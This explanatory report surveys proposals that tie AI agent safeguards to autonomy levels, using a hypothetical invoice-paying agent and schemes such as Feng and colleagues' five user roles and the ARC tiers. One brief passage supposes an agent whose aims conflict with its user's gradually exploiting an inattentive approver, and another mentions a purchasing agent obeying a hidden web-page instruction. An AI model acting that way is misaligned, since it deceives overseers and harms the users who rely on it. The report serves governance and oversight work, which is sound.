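# Safeguards and obligations that rise with an AI agent's autonomy

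## Agents, autonomy and the case for rising safeguards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with limited supervision. It acts through tools, which are outside systems such as a web browser, an email account or a bank's payment service. A chatbot can draft a letter for a person to send, while an agent can also send the letter, read the reply and act on it.

Many proposals hold that using an AI agent requires more precautions the more it does on its own. Some precautions are safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that limit harm, such as a monitor that can block a payment. Others are obligations, which are duties to someone else, such as reporting an incident, carrying insurance or holding a licence. A tiered scheme is a published proposal that ranks agents by autonomy or a similar measure and requires more safeguards or obligations at higher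 levels.

### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that it can cover a system that calls tools, one that pursues a multi-step objective independently and one that adapts its behaviour over time, and that each needs a different kind of test. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that does tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic defines it as a system in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A rule that applies simply to "agents" would therefore cover very different systems. The paper also describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

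Most of the agents discussed here are built around a language model. On its own, the model only produces outputs such as text. Scaffolding, the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, planning prompts and tools, lets it act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, an early scaffolding program that passes a high-level goal to a language model. In each round, the model writes its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

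Since a builder can add these parts a little at a time, no clear line separates agents from other AI systems. In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, proposed treating "agenticness" as a matter of degree with four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
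- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed, for instance because they involve many tools, several parties or a long stretch of time.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Rule-based customer service has less of it than human staff do.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain circumstances has more of it than an ordinary car.

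A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices. It reads each invoice as it arrives, checks it against the company's purchase records and pays it through the bank. It handles 400 invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each. It gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, or two a day, by paying the wrong supplier, paying the wrong amount or paying the same bill twice.

### The parties

The developer builds the AI model behind the agent. The deployer turns that model into a working agent and runs it for users, which includes writing the agent's standing instructions, connecting its tools and providing an interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. The compute provider runs the computers the agent operates on, so it may be able to stop the agent when nobody else can or will. Third parties are the other people and organisations that the agent deals with.

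Suppose a software firm builds the invoice agent on another company's model and sells it to a manufacturer. The company that made the model is the developer, the software firm is the deployer, and the manufacturer is the user. The suppliers and the bank are third parties, and a supplier may never learn that an agent paid it.

In practice the roles overlap. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's model and infrastructure. OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with the firm, which may take on some of the developer's responsibilities if it trains the model further on its own data. Authors also define the roles differently. For Chan and colleagues, whoever builds the scaffolding can count as a developer, whereas Shavit and colleagues treat building the larger system as the deployer's job. Anyone comparing duties across proposals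 has to check which definitions each one uses, because the same firm can have different duties under each.

The division matters because several parties can usually prevent the same harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who lives outside Japan and asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have chosen not to delegate purchasing, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore propose that at least one person, company or other legal entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, though they do not settle which one. Responsibility may also depend on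 the setting. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of it than a patient who uses one at home, where more may fall on the app's maker.

### Autonomy, capability and reach

Autonomy is how far an agent is designed to act without a person's involvement. Capability is what the agent can do, and how well. Reach, which some authors call agency, is what the agent's tools and permissions let it change in the world.

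The invoice agent's deployer could ask a clerk to confirm every payment, only large ones, or none. The model would read invoices equally well in each case, and only the agent's autonomy would differ. The deployer could also remove the agent's bank access and let it write entries in a draft ledger. The agent might then run all night unsupervised and still move no money, so it would have high autonomy but very little reach.

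Published definitions often blend these properties. Chan and colleagues' definition of agency combines acting directly in the world, which is close to reach, with needing little human intervention, which is autonomy. Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from performance on a given task, but their "independent execution" depends on whether a system can *reliably* achieve its goals with little supervision, which is partly a matter of capability. Lassiter and Bent distinguish more clearly between autonomy, which they treat as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and an agent's effect on its surroundings, which they call environmental interaction.

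A developer can test a model's capability before release, but Chan and colleagues note that such tests miss later changes by deployers and users, who may train the model further, connect it to outside services or build scaffolding around it. Two agents built on the same model can have different tools and instructions, so an autonomy rating that a developer assigned to the model alone would be a poor guide to either agent's autonomy.

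The nonprofit evaluator METR updated its measurements of AI capability in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that that week measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it, not how long an agent can be left alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Success on checkable tasks also doesn't carry over fully to work that needs judgment. Deciding whether an unusual invoice is fraudulent, for example, is often harder to check than matching an invoice to a purchase order. In a test described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time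 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models' attempts came close to METR's standard.

A deployer can keep a clerk in the process however capable its agent is, but a more capable agent makes the clerk's cost harder to justify. Chan and colleagues expect that as agents become better, faster and cheaper, delegating to them will become the more competitive choice. Shavit and colleagues describe how this could turn into a race. A software company that believes its rival is using unsupervised coding agents may drop its own checks to keep up, and both companies then ship insecure code that neither would have accepted without the pressure to compete.

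### The precautionary argument

The argument starts with what a person adds by approving or watching an agent's actions. A clerk who confirms payments may notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, and can refuse to pay until someone calls the supplier. The clerk also works slowly, which limits how much can go wrong in an hour.

Without that person, as Chan and colleagues put it, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession and cause significant effects before anyone notices. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the money leaves at once, and the agent keeps paying invoices until the right supplier complains or an accountant finds the error. The user's own knowledge also no longer limits what they can do, as it did when they had to guide every step. An agent working alone could perform tasks that used to need an expert, including harmful ones, for an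 untrained person.

Several features of agents can make the delay before discovery worse. Long tasks require many correct actions in a row, so rare errors accumulate. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chain succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, which shrinks towards zero as the chain grows. Agents can also start sub-agents, each of which may fail in its own way and have to be stopped separately. Some harm is also hard to see in any single action. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decisions and then analyses how the new employees perform. A bias in its choices could become entrenched long before anyone compared enough hires to detect it.

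If people no longer supply the checks, something else has to. Organisations already accept this when one person delegates to another. Shareholders, for example, rely on audits, reports and the legal duties of directors rather than approving each purchase a company makes. Chan and colleagues argue that delegation to agents needs comparable arrangements. The checks should increase with autonomy because each step up the scale removes more of what the person used to do. The argument is precautionary because it does not depend on evidence that agents cause frequent harm today. When Chan and colleagues made it in 2024, they acknowledged that agents sometimes struggled with even simple tasks.

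The strength of the argument depends partly on how well the human check worked. Shavit and colleagues warn that a person who must approve many decisions has little time to consider each one. A clerk who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day may catch very few errors, and removing that clerk would then reduce safety only slightly. For the same reason, a safeguard that restores the clerk's approval may add little protection.

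The case for rising safeguards is harder to make when an agent is reliable. If the invoice agent made fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced, the company would have fewer wrong payments with nobody in the loop, and the argument would have to rest on the speed and scale of failures instead of their frequency. For example, Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and which keeps a few employees to handle those cases. A fault that disabled every chatbot at once would halt loan approvals, because the company has only enough staff for the ordinary failures. After long experience of routine operation, managers would have little reason to pay for more.

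The safeguards an agent needs also depend on its reach. An unsupervised agent confined to a draft ledger is much less dangerous than a closely supervised one that can empty a bank account, yet a scheme based only on autonomy would put stricter safeguards on the first. Chan and colleagues tie the amount of information that should be collected about an agent to the risk of its activity or field of use, which depends on more than autonomy. The precautionary argument is strongest as a comparison between agents with similar reach, where the one with less human involvement needs more safeguards of other kinds.

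Safeguards can also make agents less useful. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a radiology agent that compiles reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions without supervision, so the radiologist has time for many more patients. Requiring the radiologist to approve every question would use up much of the time saved. Monitoring and record-keeping leave the agent free to work but can expose private information about its users. These drawbacks are a reason to let safeguards rise gradually instead of requiring all of them for every agent.

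### Two early documents

Both early documents setting out this case had exploratory aims. In OpenAI's white paper of December 2023, Shavit and colleagues sought to start agreement on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, so that after an accident people could ask who had departed from them. The seven practices are checking that an agent suits its task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for some, setting sensible default behaviour, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping the ability to interrupt it. They list open questions about each practice and say that all seven together are not enough to remove the risks of even the systems of their day. OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on making agents safe, with a deadline of 20 January 2024, according to *OpenAI research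 grants*, a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2024, focuses more narrowly on information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper assesses three ways to obtain this information: identifiers that mark an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It calls for more study of these measures, including their effects on privacy and the concentration of power, but not for their immediate adoption.

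Neither document contains a numbered scale. Shavit and colleagues mention "level 3" automated driving as an illustration but offer no equivalent for AI agents. They say further precautions may be needed as systems become more agentic, and Chan and colleagues say more comprehensive data collection may be justified for high-risk agents. The invoice agent's deployer could follow both documents closely and still not know whether letting the clerk skip the small payments requires a new safeguard.

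## Deciding how autonomous an agent is and should be

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a numbered scale, which the two early documents lack. They grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user, who may be a person or another agent, and they treat that role as the builders' choice. To show this, they take an agent assigned to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI and change only how it works with its user, keeping its model, tools and assignment the same.

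### Five roles for the user

The invoice agent's user is the manufacturer, and a clerk plays the user's part.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help with pieces of it. The clerk opens an invoice, asks the agent to find the matching purchase order, and makes the payment herself.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. The agent handles routine suppliers while the clerk handles disputed bills, and she can edit anything the agent has entered.
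- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work, and turns to the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. The agent drafts the week's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers should wait if cash is short.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent involves the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs consent. It pays most invoices and waits for the clerk's approval when a supplier's bank details have changed.
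- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot give the agent any input. The agent pays all 400 invoices a day and the clerk reads the log.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent stops for the clerk at both. Feng and colleagues separate them by what the agent asks. A Level 3 agent might ask the user what a report should contain, while a Level 4 agent might pick a format and ask the user to approve it. The invoice agent would be at Level 3 if it asked how to treat a bill that looks like a duplicate, and at Level 4 if it marked the bill as a duplicate and asked the clerk to confirm.

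An agent that prepares every payment itself but needs a clerk to click before each one goes out is harder to assign a level. Feng and colleagues write that an agent which must consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy, but a clerk who only clicks is an approver, which is Level 4. If the clerk no longer has to approve small payments, the agent stays at Level 4 if the deployer had already rated it there, but rises three levels if the deployer had rated it Level 1.

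Other papers have adopted the scale with small changes that matter at Level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, lets the Level 5 user only monitor the agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) lets that user intervene as well. A contract that sets duties for "Level 5" agents should therefore state whether the clerk must have an off-switch, and whether she may intervene without switching the agent off.

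### Other scales

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, a six-level standard for driving automation. At Level 0, the driver does everything. At Level 1, one automated function helps the driver. At Level 2, several functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its specified conditions, and a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

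A driving level implies some competence, since a Level 5 car has to cope with every road, but the agent levels of Feng and colleagues do not. An incompetent agent can run at Level 5, and one of the few settings in which they think Level 5 may be justified is a closed environment where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. The level numbers also don't correspond, because a Level 4 car needs no human driver, at least within its conditions, while a Level 4 agent still waits for approval.

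*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving scale to agents in general, with levels from A.0 to A.5. An A.3 agent does most tasks alone but relies on a person's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything alone in certain circumstances and works under oversight in all others. If the invoice agent paid known suppliers unattended and left the rest to the clerk, it would fit A.4.

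"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, names each level after the AI system's role instead of the user's, which reverses the meaning of some words it shares with Feng and colleagues' scale. At Level 2 in "Levels of AGI", a "consultant" is an AI system that a person asks for advice, whereas at Level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scale, it is a person whom the agent asks. Anyone comparing two ratings needs to check whether each label describes the AI system or the user.

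### Measuring the level

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also outlines a test, the assisted evaluation, in which an agent attempts a set of tasks while a person or another AI system stands by to help. The tester first chooses the score, *T*, that counts as success.

1. The agent works alone. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with the sort of help a Level 4 user gives, such as approving and rejecting actions. After each further failure the helper does more, moving to Level 3 consultation and then to shared work, until the agent passes. The helper keeps a record throughout.
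3. The tester reads the record of the successful round and matches the help to one of the five levels.

An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so a tester can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

Suppose the invoice agent's deployer runs the test on 1,000 old invoices whose correct payments it knows. Working alone, the agent gets five wrong and scores 99.5%. When a clerk approves or rejects its payments, the clerk catches three of the mistakes, the agent corrects them, and the score rises to 99.8%. The agent is at Level 4 if *T* is 99.8% and at Level 5 if *T* is 99%, and Feng and colleagues give no rule for choosing *T*. The result also depends partly on luck, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% will make two or fewer mistakes in 1,000 about one time in eight, and would then pass at 99.8% without help.

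A more basic difficulty is that the test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, while the definition of autonomy concerns how much freedom its builders give it. A weak agent that needed a collaborator to pass the test, and so was rated Level 2, may run at Level 5 because its deployer lets it pay every invoice unsupervised. A strong agent may pass alone and be rated Level 5, yet have less freedom in use because the company's bank holds every payment until a clerk releases it. The weak agent is the more worrying case for a rule about safeguards, because its low rating would make it look as though it needed fewer of them.

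An agent's code partly shows how autonomous the agent is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, without running them. It scores each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the software directs the agents' interactions, how it involves people, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing.

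Some of these scores come directly from a single setting, such as AutoGen's "human input mode", which has three values. Under "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step; under "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop; under "never", it runs without waiting for anyone. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score on this attribute.

Three researchers scored the applications, and their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings.

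Inspecting an agent's code costs little and carries no risk that the agent does damage during the test, but the results can mislead. An agent set to "always" ask for human input may still continue without it after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. An agent may consult a person while its sub-agents do not. Cihon and colleagues note that inspecting code gives little information about how people respond once the system is running. They leave open whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

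A deployer can learn more by using both methods, since the code shows how much freedom an agent has and the assisted evaluation shows how much it can handle. If the agent has more freedom than it can handle, the deployer should either add human involvement or improve the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with this mismatch. They could send email, run commands and manage files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. This put them at Level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5, because a Level 3 agent must notice its own limits and hand over control in time.

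### Choosing a level

Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and Level 4 for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it can make sense where people would only introduce errors, for instance because the material is too complex for them to follow.

A deployer first has to find out whether the agent can do the job. Shavit and colleagues want either the deployer or the user to test it across the conditions they expect in practice. They describe an early deployer that was building an agent to troubleshoot cloud-computing problems and tested it separately on gathering information, calculating and reasoning. When there are too many subtasks to test, they suggest starting with risky ones, such as financial transactions. For the invoice agent, that means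 testing the payment step more thoroughly than the reading step.

A long task can be unreliable even when each step is reliable. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99.5% of the time, all 50 succeed only about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Raising that to 99% would require each step to succeed about 99.98% of the time. If a person checked the work after step 25 and corrected every error, the success rate would rise from 78% to about 88%, because only the last 25 steps could then cause the task to fail.

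The invoice agent's payments are separate tasks, so one wrong payment need not affect the next. Errors would compound much more if the company also asked the agent to close its monthly accounts, where each figure depends on earlier ones. The calculation is only a rough guide, because an agent may notice and fix its own mistakes, or one underlying problem may cause the same mistake at several steps. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. They leave open how much testing is enough, and suggest relying more on human approval of high-stakes actions until the tests improve.

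Once the deployer has an error rate, it can compare the harm from unreviewed actions with the cost of reviewing them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model. Let *a* be the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is

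*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

(This *T* is a cost, not the test score above.) The number *β* sets how fast errors spread when fewer actions are reviewed. The book gives the example of an imaginary purchasing agent that obeys a hidden instruction on a supplier's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

If *β* is zero, the company should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If *β* is positive and *h* is below *c*, setting the slope of *T(a)* to zero gives the cheapest share of unreviewed actions:

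*a\* = (c − h) / 2βh*

With *β* at 1.5 and harm at 0.8 times the review cost, *a\** is 0.08, so people should review almost everything. The book also reports an *a\** of 0.78 when harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 0.67 for that ratio and 0.78 for a ratio of 0.3. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that full autonomy is not worthwhile even when harm is below the review cost. With the same *β*, however, their formula shows that it is worthwhile when harm is a quarter of the review cost or less.

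For the invoice agent, the share of payments the company should review depends heavily on how much money it can recover from wrong payments. Suppose a review takes a clerk three minutes and costs $2, and *β* is again 1.5. Since 0.5% of payments go wrong and the average payment is $2,000, the expected loss per unreviewed payment is $10 if the company recovers nothing, and it should review every payment. If it recovers 90% of the money, the expected loss is $1 and it should review two-thirds of the payments. If it recovers 96%, the expected loss is 40 cents and it should review none.

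| Share of misdirected money recovered | Expected loss per unreviewed payment | Share of payments to review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | All |
| 90% | $1.00 | Two-thirds |
| 96% | $0.40 | None |

Nobody has estimated the model's parameters for a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, and *β* would be especially hard to measure. The model also assumes that a review always prevents the harm and that all actions are alike. A deployer can relax both assumptions with simpler arithmetic. Without *β*, and with 90% of the money recovered, a $2 review pays for itself on invoices above $4,000, because the expected loss at that size is 0.5% of a tenth of $4,000, or $2. If the clerk catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to $8,000.

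Besides cost, law and staffing limit a company's options. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the law may reserve some decisions for people whatever the savings, such as decisions with legal effects on a person under European data protection law. Checking all 400 invoices would take 20 hours a day, more than two full-time clerks can manage.

### Objections to using the level as a trigger

A rule that requires a safeguard at Level 4 works only if people can agree on an agent's level and that level stays the same for a while. One objection is that most useful agents run at several levels at once. The invoice agent may match bills to purchase records unsupervised, consult the clerk about disputes, and wait for her approval when bank details change. Darapaneni and colleagues reach the same view from their cost model, whose solution is "a schedule of autonomy by action class, not a single number".

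It is more sensible to assign a level to each kind of action the agent takes, with safeguards to match, than to give the whole agent one rating. Rating it by its highest level would put it at Level 5 just because it reads invoices unattended, while rating it by its lowest would let a deployer escape most duties by adding one trivial consultation. Assigning separate levels does, however, give the deployer more to document and an inspector more to check.

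An agent's level of autonomy can also change in seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent asked for approval before running commands or changing files, but users could turn off all these requests with a single setting. A supplier's update can raise the level too, as when Anthropic later made a mode with fewer requests the default for many subscribers.

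Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. These users are not approvers in Feng and colleagues' sense, nor are they observers, since they can redirect the agent.

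A rule could instead depend on the highest level an agent's settings allow, whatever level it is using. Feng and colleagues take a similar approach in their proposed autonomy certificates, which would state a maximum level and lapse if the agent's tools or environment changed. The drawback is that any agent with a switch for turning off approvals would count as Level 5 from the start. A deployer that wanted lighter duties would have to lock the switch so its own staff could not use it.

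The most serious objection is that some approvers always consent. Feng and colleagues themselves conclude that a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a Level 4 agent that can do so after a simple approval. If Level 4 carried lighter duties, a deployer could reduce its obligations by paying someone to approve every request. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit an inattentive approver and gradually win approval for riskier actions.

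An inattentive approver still slows the agent down and can stop it when a supplier calls to complain. But with such an approver, Level 4 is much closer to Level 5 than either is to Level 2, where the user does part of the work and sees what the agent produces. A rule could therefore count approval as human involvement only where the deployer can show that its approvers refuse bad actions.

### Grading autonomy and reach separately

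None of these fixes addresses reach. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and reach (which they call "agency") as separate ways to control an agent, but they define levels only for autonomy.

Safin and Balta add five levels for an agent's reach. At Level 1, an agent only reasons about material it receives. At Level 2 it can use safe local tools, and at Level 3 it can read outside sources but not change them. A Level 4 agent can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. A Level 5 agent can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Who authorises an action doesn't affect how easily it can be reversed, so a payment is just as hard to recover when the clerk has approved it.

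The invoice agent's actions then receive two ratings each.

| Action | Clerk's part | Autonomy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to purchase records | Reads the log | 5 | 3 |
| Save a payment as a draft | Reads the log | 5 | 4 |
| Pay a known supplier up to $4,000 | Reads the log | 5 | 5 |
| Pay a larger bill, or one with new bank details | Approves | 4 | 5 |

A scheme based on autonomy alone would set the same requirements for the top three rows and lighter ones for the bottom row. Rating both autonomy and reach shows that small payments to known suppliers need the strictest automatic safeguards, because nobody approves them and they are hard to reverse. However, the reach scale doesn't distinguish a $20 payment from a $2 million one, so a deployer would still need dollar limits.

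Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do take the size of the effect into account. Their measure of reach, efficacy, runs from E.0 to E.5. It combines how much an agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world. An agent with limited powers over physical objects gets E.3, the same as one with intermediate powers acting through people. Bank transfers fit this scale poorly, since no person carries them out and they move no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement.

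The two ratings are also hard to keep separate. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy independently of what an agent has permission to do. Its levels run from A0, where an agent only observes, to A4, where it can act and delegate to others. Yet A1 limits an agent's reach, because an agent at that level can analyse and recommend but cannot itself cause any consequential effect.

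Safin and Balta grade the two properties separately but argue that a deployer should not choose them separately. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent's reach must be limited to what it can handle reliably by itself. They consider an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard workable at high autonomy, because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that completes a whole procurement process and commits each step to the record faces the highest barriers. They also draw curves joining equally workable designs, but the curves are only sketches and are not based on a formula. For the invoice agent, this means that unattended payments need tighter limits than unattended reading, but the deployer has to work out those limits itself.

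Outside inspectors may find it especially hard to judge an agent's reach, meaning what actions it can take. Researchers who scored AutoGen applications agreed far less about reach than about how the systems involved people. An inspector who sees only the invoice agent's code may not know which bank permissions its deployer granted.

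## What published schemes require at each level

Four schemes for companies that run agents, all published in 2026, attach safeguards to levels or tiers. No regulator wrote any of them, and some are much closer to a finished tool than others.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six autonomy levels to members of the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association Reavis co-founded and leads. He estimates that most organisations running agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy. He calls the levels an invitation to a conversation and is unsure whether they are worth developing, so this version is his own draft rather than an Alliance standard.

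*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes five "allowed autonomy levels" that ExxonMobil staff designed for the company's internal reviews. The levels extend a review process that the company had already run for two years using risk questionnaires and trained advisers.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sorts agents into three tiers. Three staff members of the Responsible AI Institute wrote it for risk officers, developers and regulators.

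Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher, defines levels A0 to A4 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. They are part of his "Trading Governance Profile", a set of rules for software that trades shares, and he does not present them as universal.

### What moves an agent up a level

In Reavis's scheme, an agent's level rises as people approve less of its work. At Level 1, a person approves every action. At Level 2, a person approves a whole plan, such as a queue of customer requests, and the agent carries it out alone. At Level 3, people set boundaries in advance, and the agent asks only when a case falls outside them. At Level 4, people watch for anomalies and step in when they see one. A Level 5 agent can set its own goals.

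On Feng and colleagues' scale, a clerk who approves 400 payments one at a time and a clerk who approves the day's batch with one click are both "approvers". But Reavis puts the agent at Level 1 in the first case and at Level 2 in the second, where the clerk should also be able to pause the batch.

In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, reviewers first rate the agent's capability on a separate scale from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole supply chain. This rating limits the agent's autonomy, so a C3 agent can run at A3 or below. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, who would be accountable and whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. If it isn't, they choose a lower autonomy level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system.

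ExxonMobil runs two systems below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The reviewers rated it C4 because it can break down a goal like this and coordinate several sub-agents, each of which would rate only C3 alone. The company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but only gives advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down the well. These cases illustrate the procedure, but Zheng and colleagues do not measure whether running the systems at lower levels prevented any harm.

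The order of the two lowest levels is odd, because an A1 agent carries out a small task when a person calls it, while an A2 agent only advises. An invoice agent that pays one bill each time a clerk tells it to could be at A1, but it would lose the power to pay if it moved up to A2.

ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the actions it can take, the systems it reaches, the sensitivity of its data and how easily people can reverse what it does. A 3 on any dimension, or Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Low scores on the other dimensions cannot offset a 3, so an advisory system that works with regulated medical data belongs in Tier 3 even if a doctor makes every decision.

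ARC also uses the average score, with 1.5 as the line between Tiers 1 and 2. The average never changes the result, because Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2. Very few agents are likely to qualify for Tier 1. The paper rates seven kinds of system as examples and places four in Tier 3 and three in Tier 2, including a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept.

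In Shajari's scheme, an agent's owner sets the maximum authority the agent can have. Within that limit, the agent can do only what current test results and other checks support. The owner's policy determines how much authority the agent gets for a given body of evidence.

### What each level adds

The table lists the main safeguards at each step. Reavis's are suggestions, and ARC's are examples from a longer catalogue.

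| Scheme | Step | What puts an agent there | What the scheme attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reavis | 0 | It informs and advises | Checks on output quality and information leaks |
| | 1 | A person approves each action | An approval gate; a business owner's permission to deploy; yearly review |
| | 2 | A person approves a plan or batch | Progress monitoring, pause and cancel, rollback; sign-off by a manager and the security team |
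| | 3 | It decides alone within set boundaries | Machine-readable boundaries, software that blocks breaches, escalation to a person, full logging; a formal review board |
| | 4 | It acts alone across a broad area | Continuous monitoring, anomaly detection, a fast kill switch; executives' documented acceptance of the risk; weekly review |
| | 5 | It sets its own goals | No adequate controls exist, so companies should not deploy it |
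| Zheng and colleagues | A1 | It does one bounded task when called | The person who called it corrects errors |
| | A2 | It advises | A person decides and acts |
| | A3 | It carries out multi-step tasks | Supervision; each action needs approval, reversibility or another mitigation |
| | A4 | It pursues a goal without step-by-step supervision | Goals, success criteria and limits set in advance; a person available for exceptions |
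| | A5 | It runs operations under a policy | A policy and boundaries authorised in advance; the organisation is accountable |
| ARC | Tier 1 | Every score is 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| | Tier 2 | The highest score is 2 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| | Tier 3 | Any score is 3, or autonomy is Level 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |
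| Shajari | A0 | It only observes | No analysis and no consequential action |
| | A1 | It analyses and proposes | Limits on the size of proposals; someone else must carry them out |
| | A2 | It acts after approval | A person's consent or an equivalent outside confirmation |
| | A3 | It acts alone within limits | Limits on value, markets and accounts, which tighten if the evidence weakens |
| | A4 | It also delegates to other agents | Limits on the authority it passes on |

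In all four schemes, the safeguards change once a person stops approving each action. Until then, that person's approval is the main control. After that, the deployer has to set limits on the agent in advance and find another way to enforce them. Reavis thinks a level is meaningful only if software enforces it. For example, a policy that confines an agent to test systems doesn't protect live systems if the agent's credentials also give it access to them.

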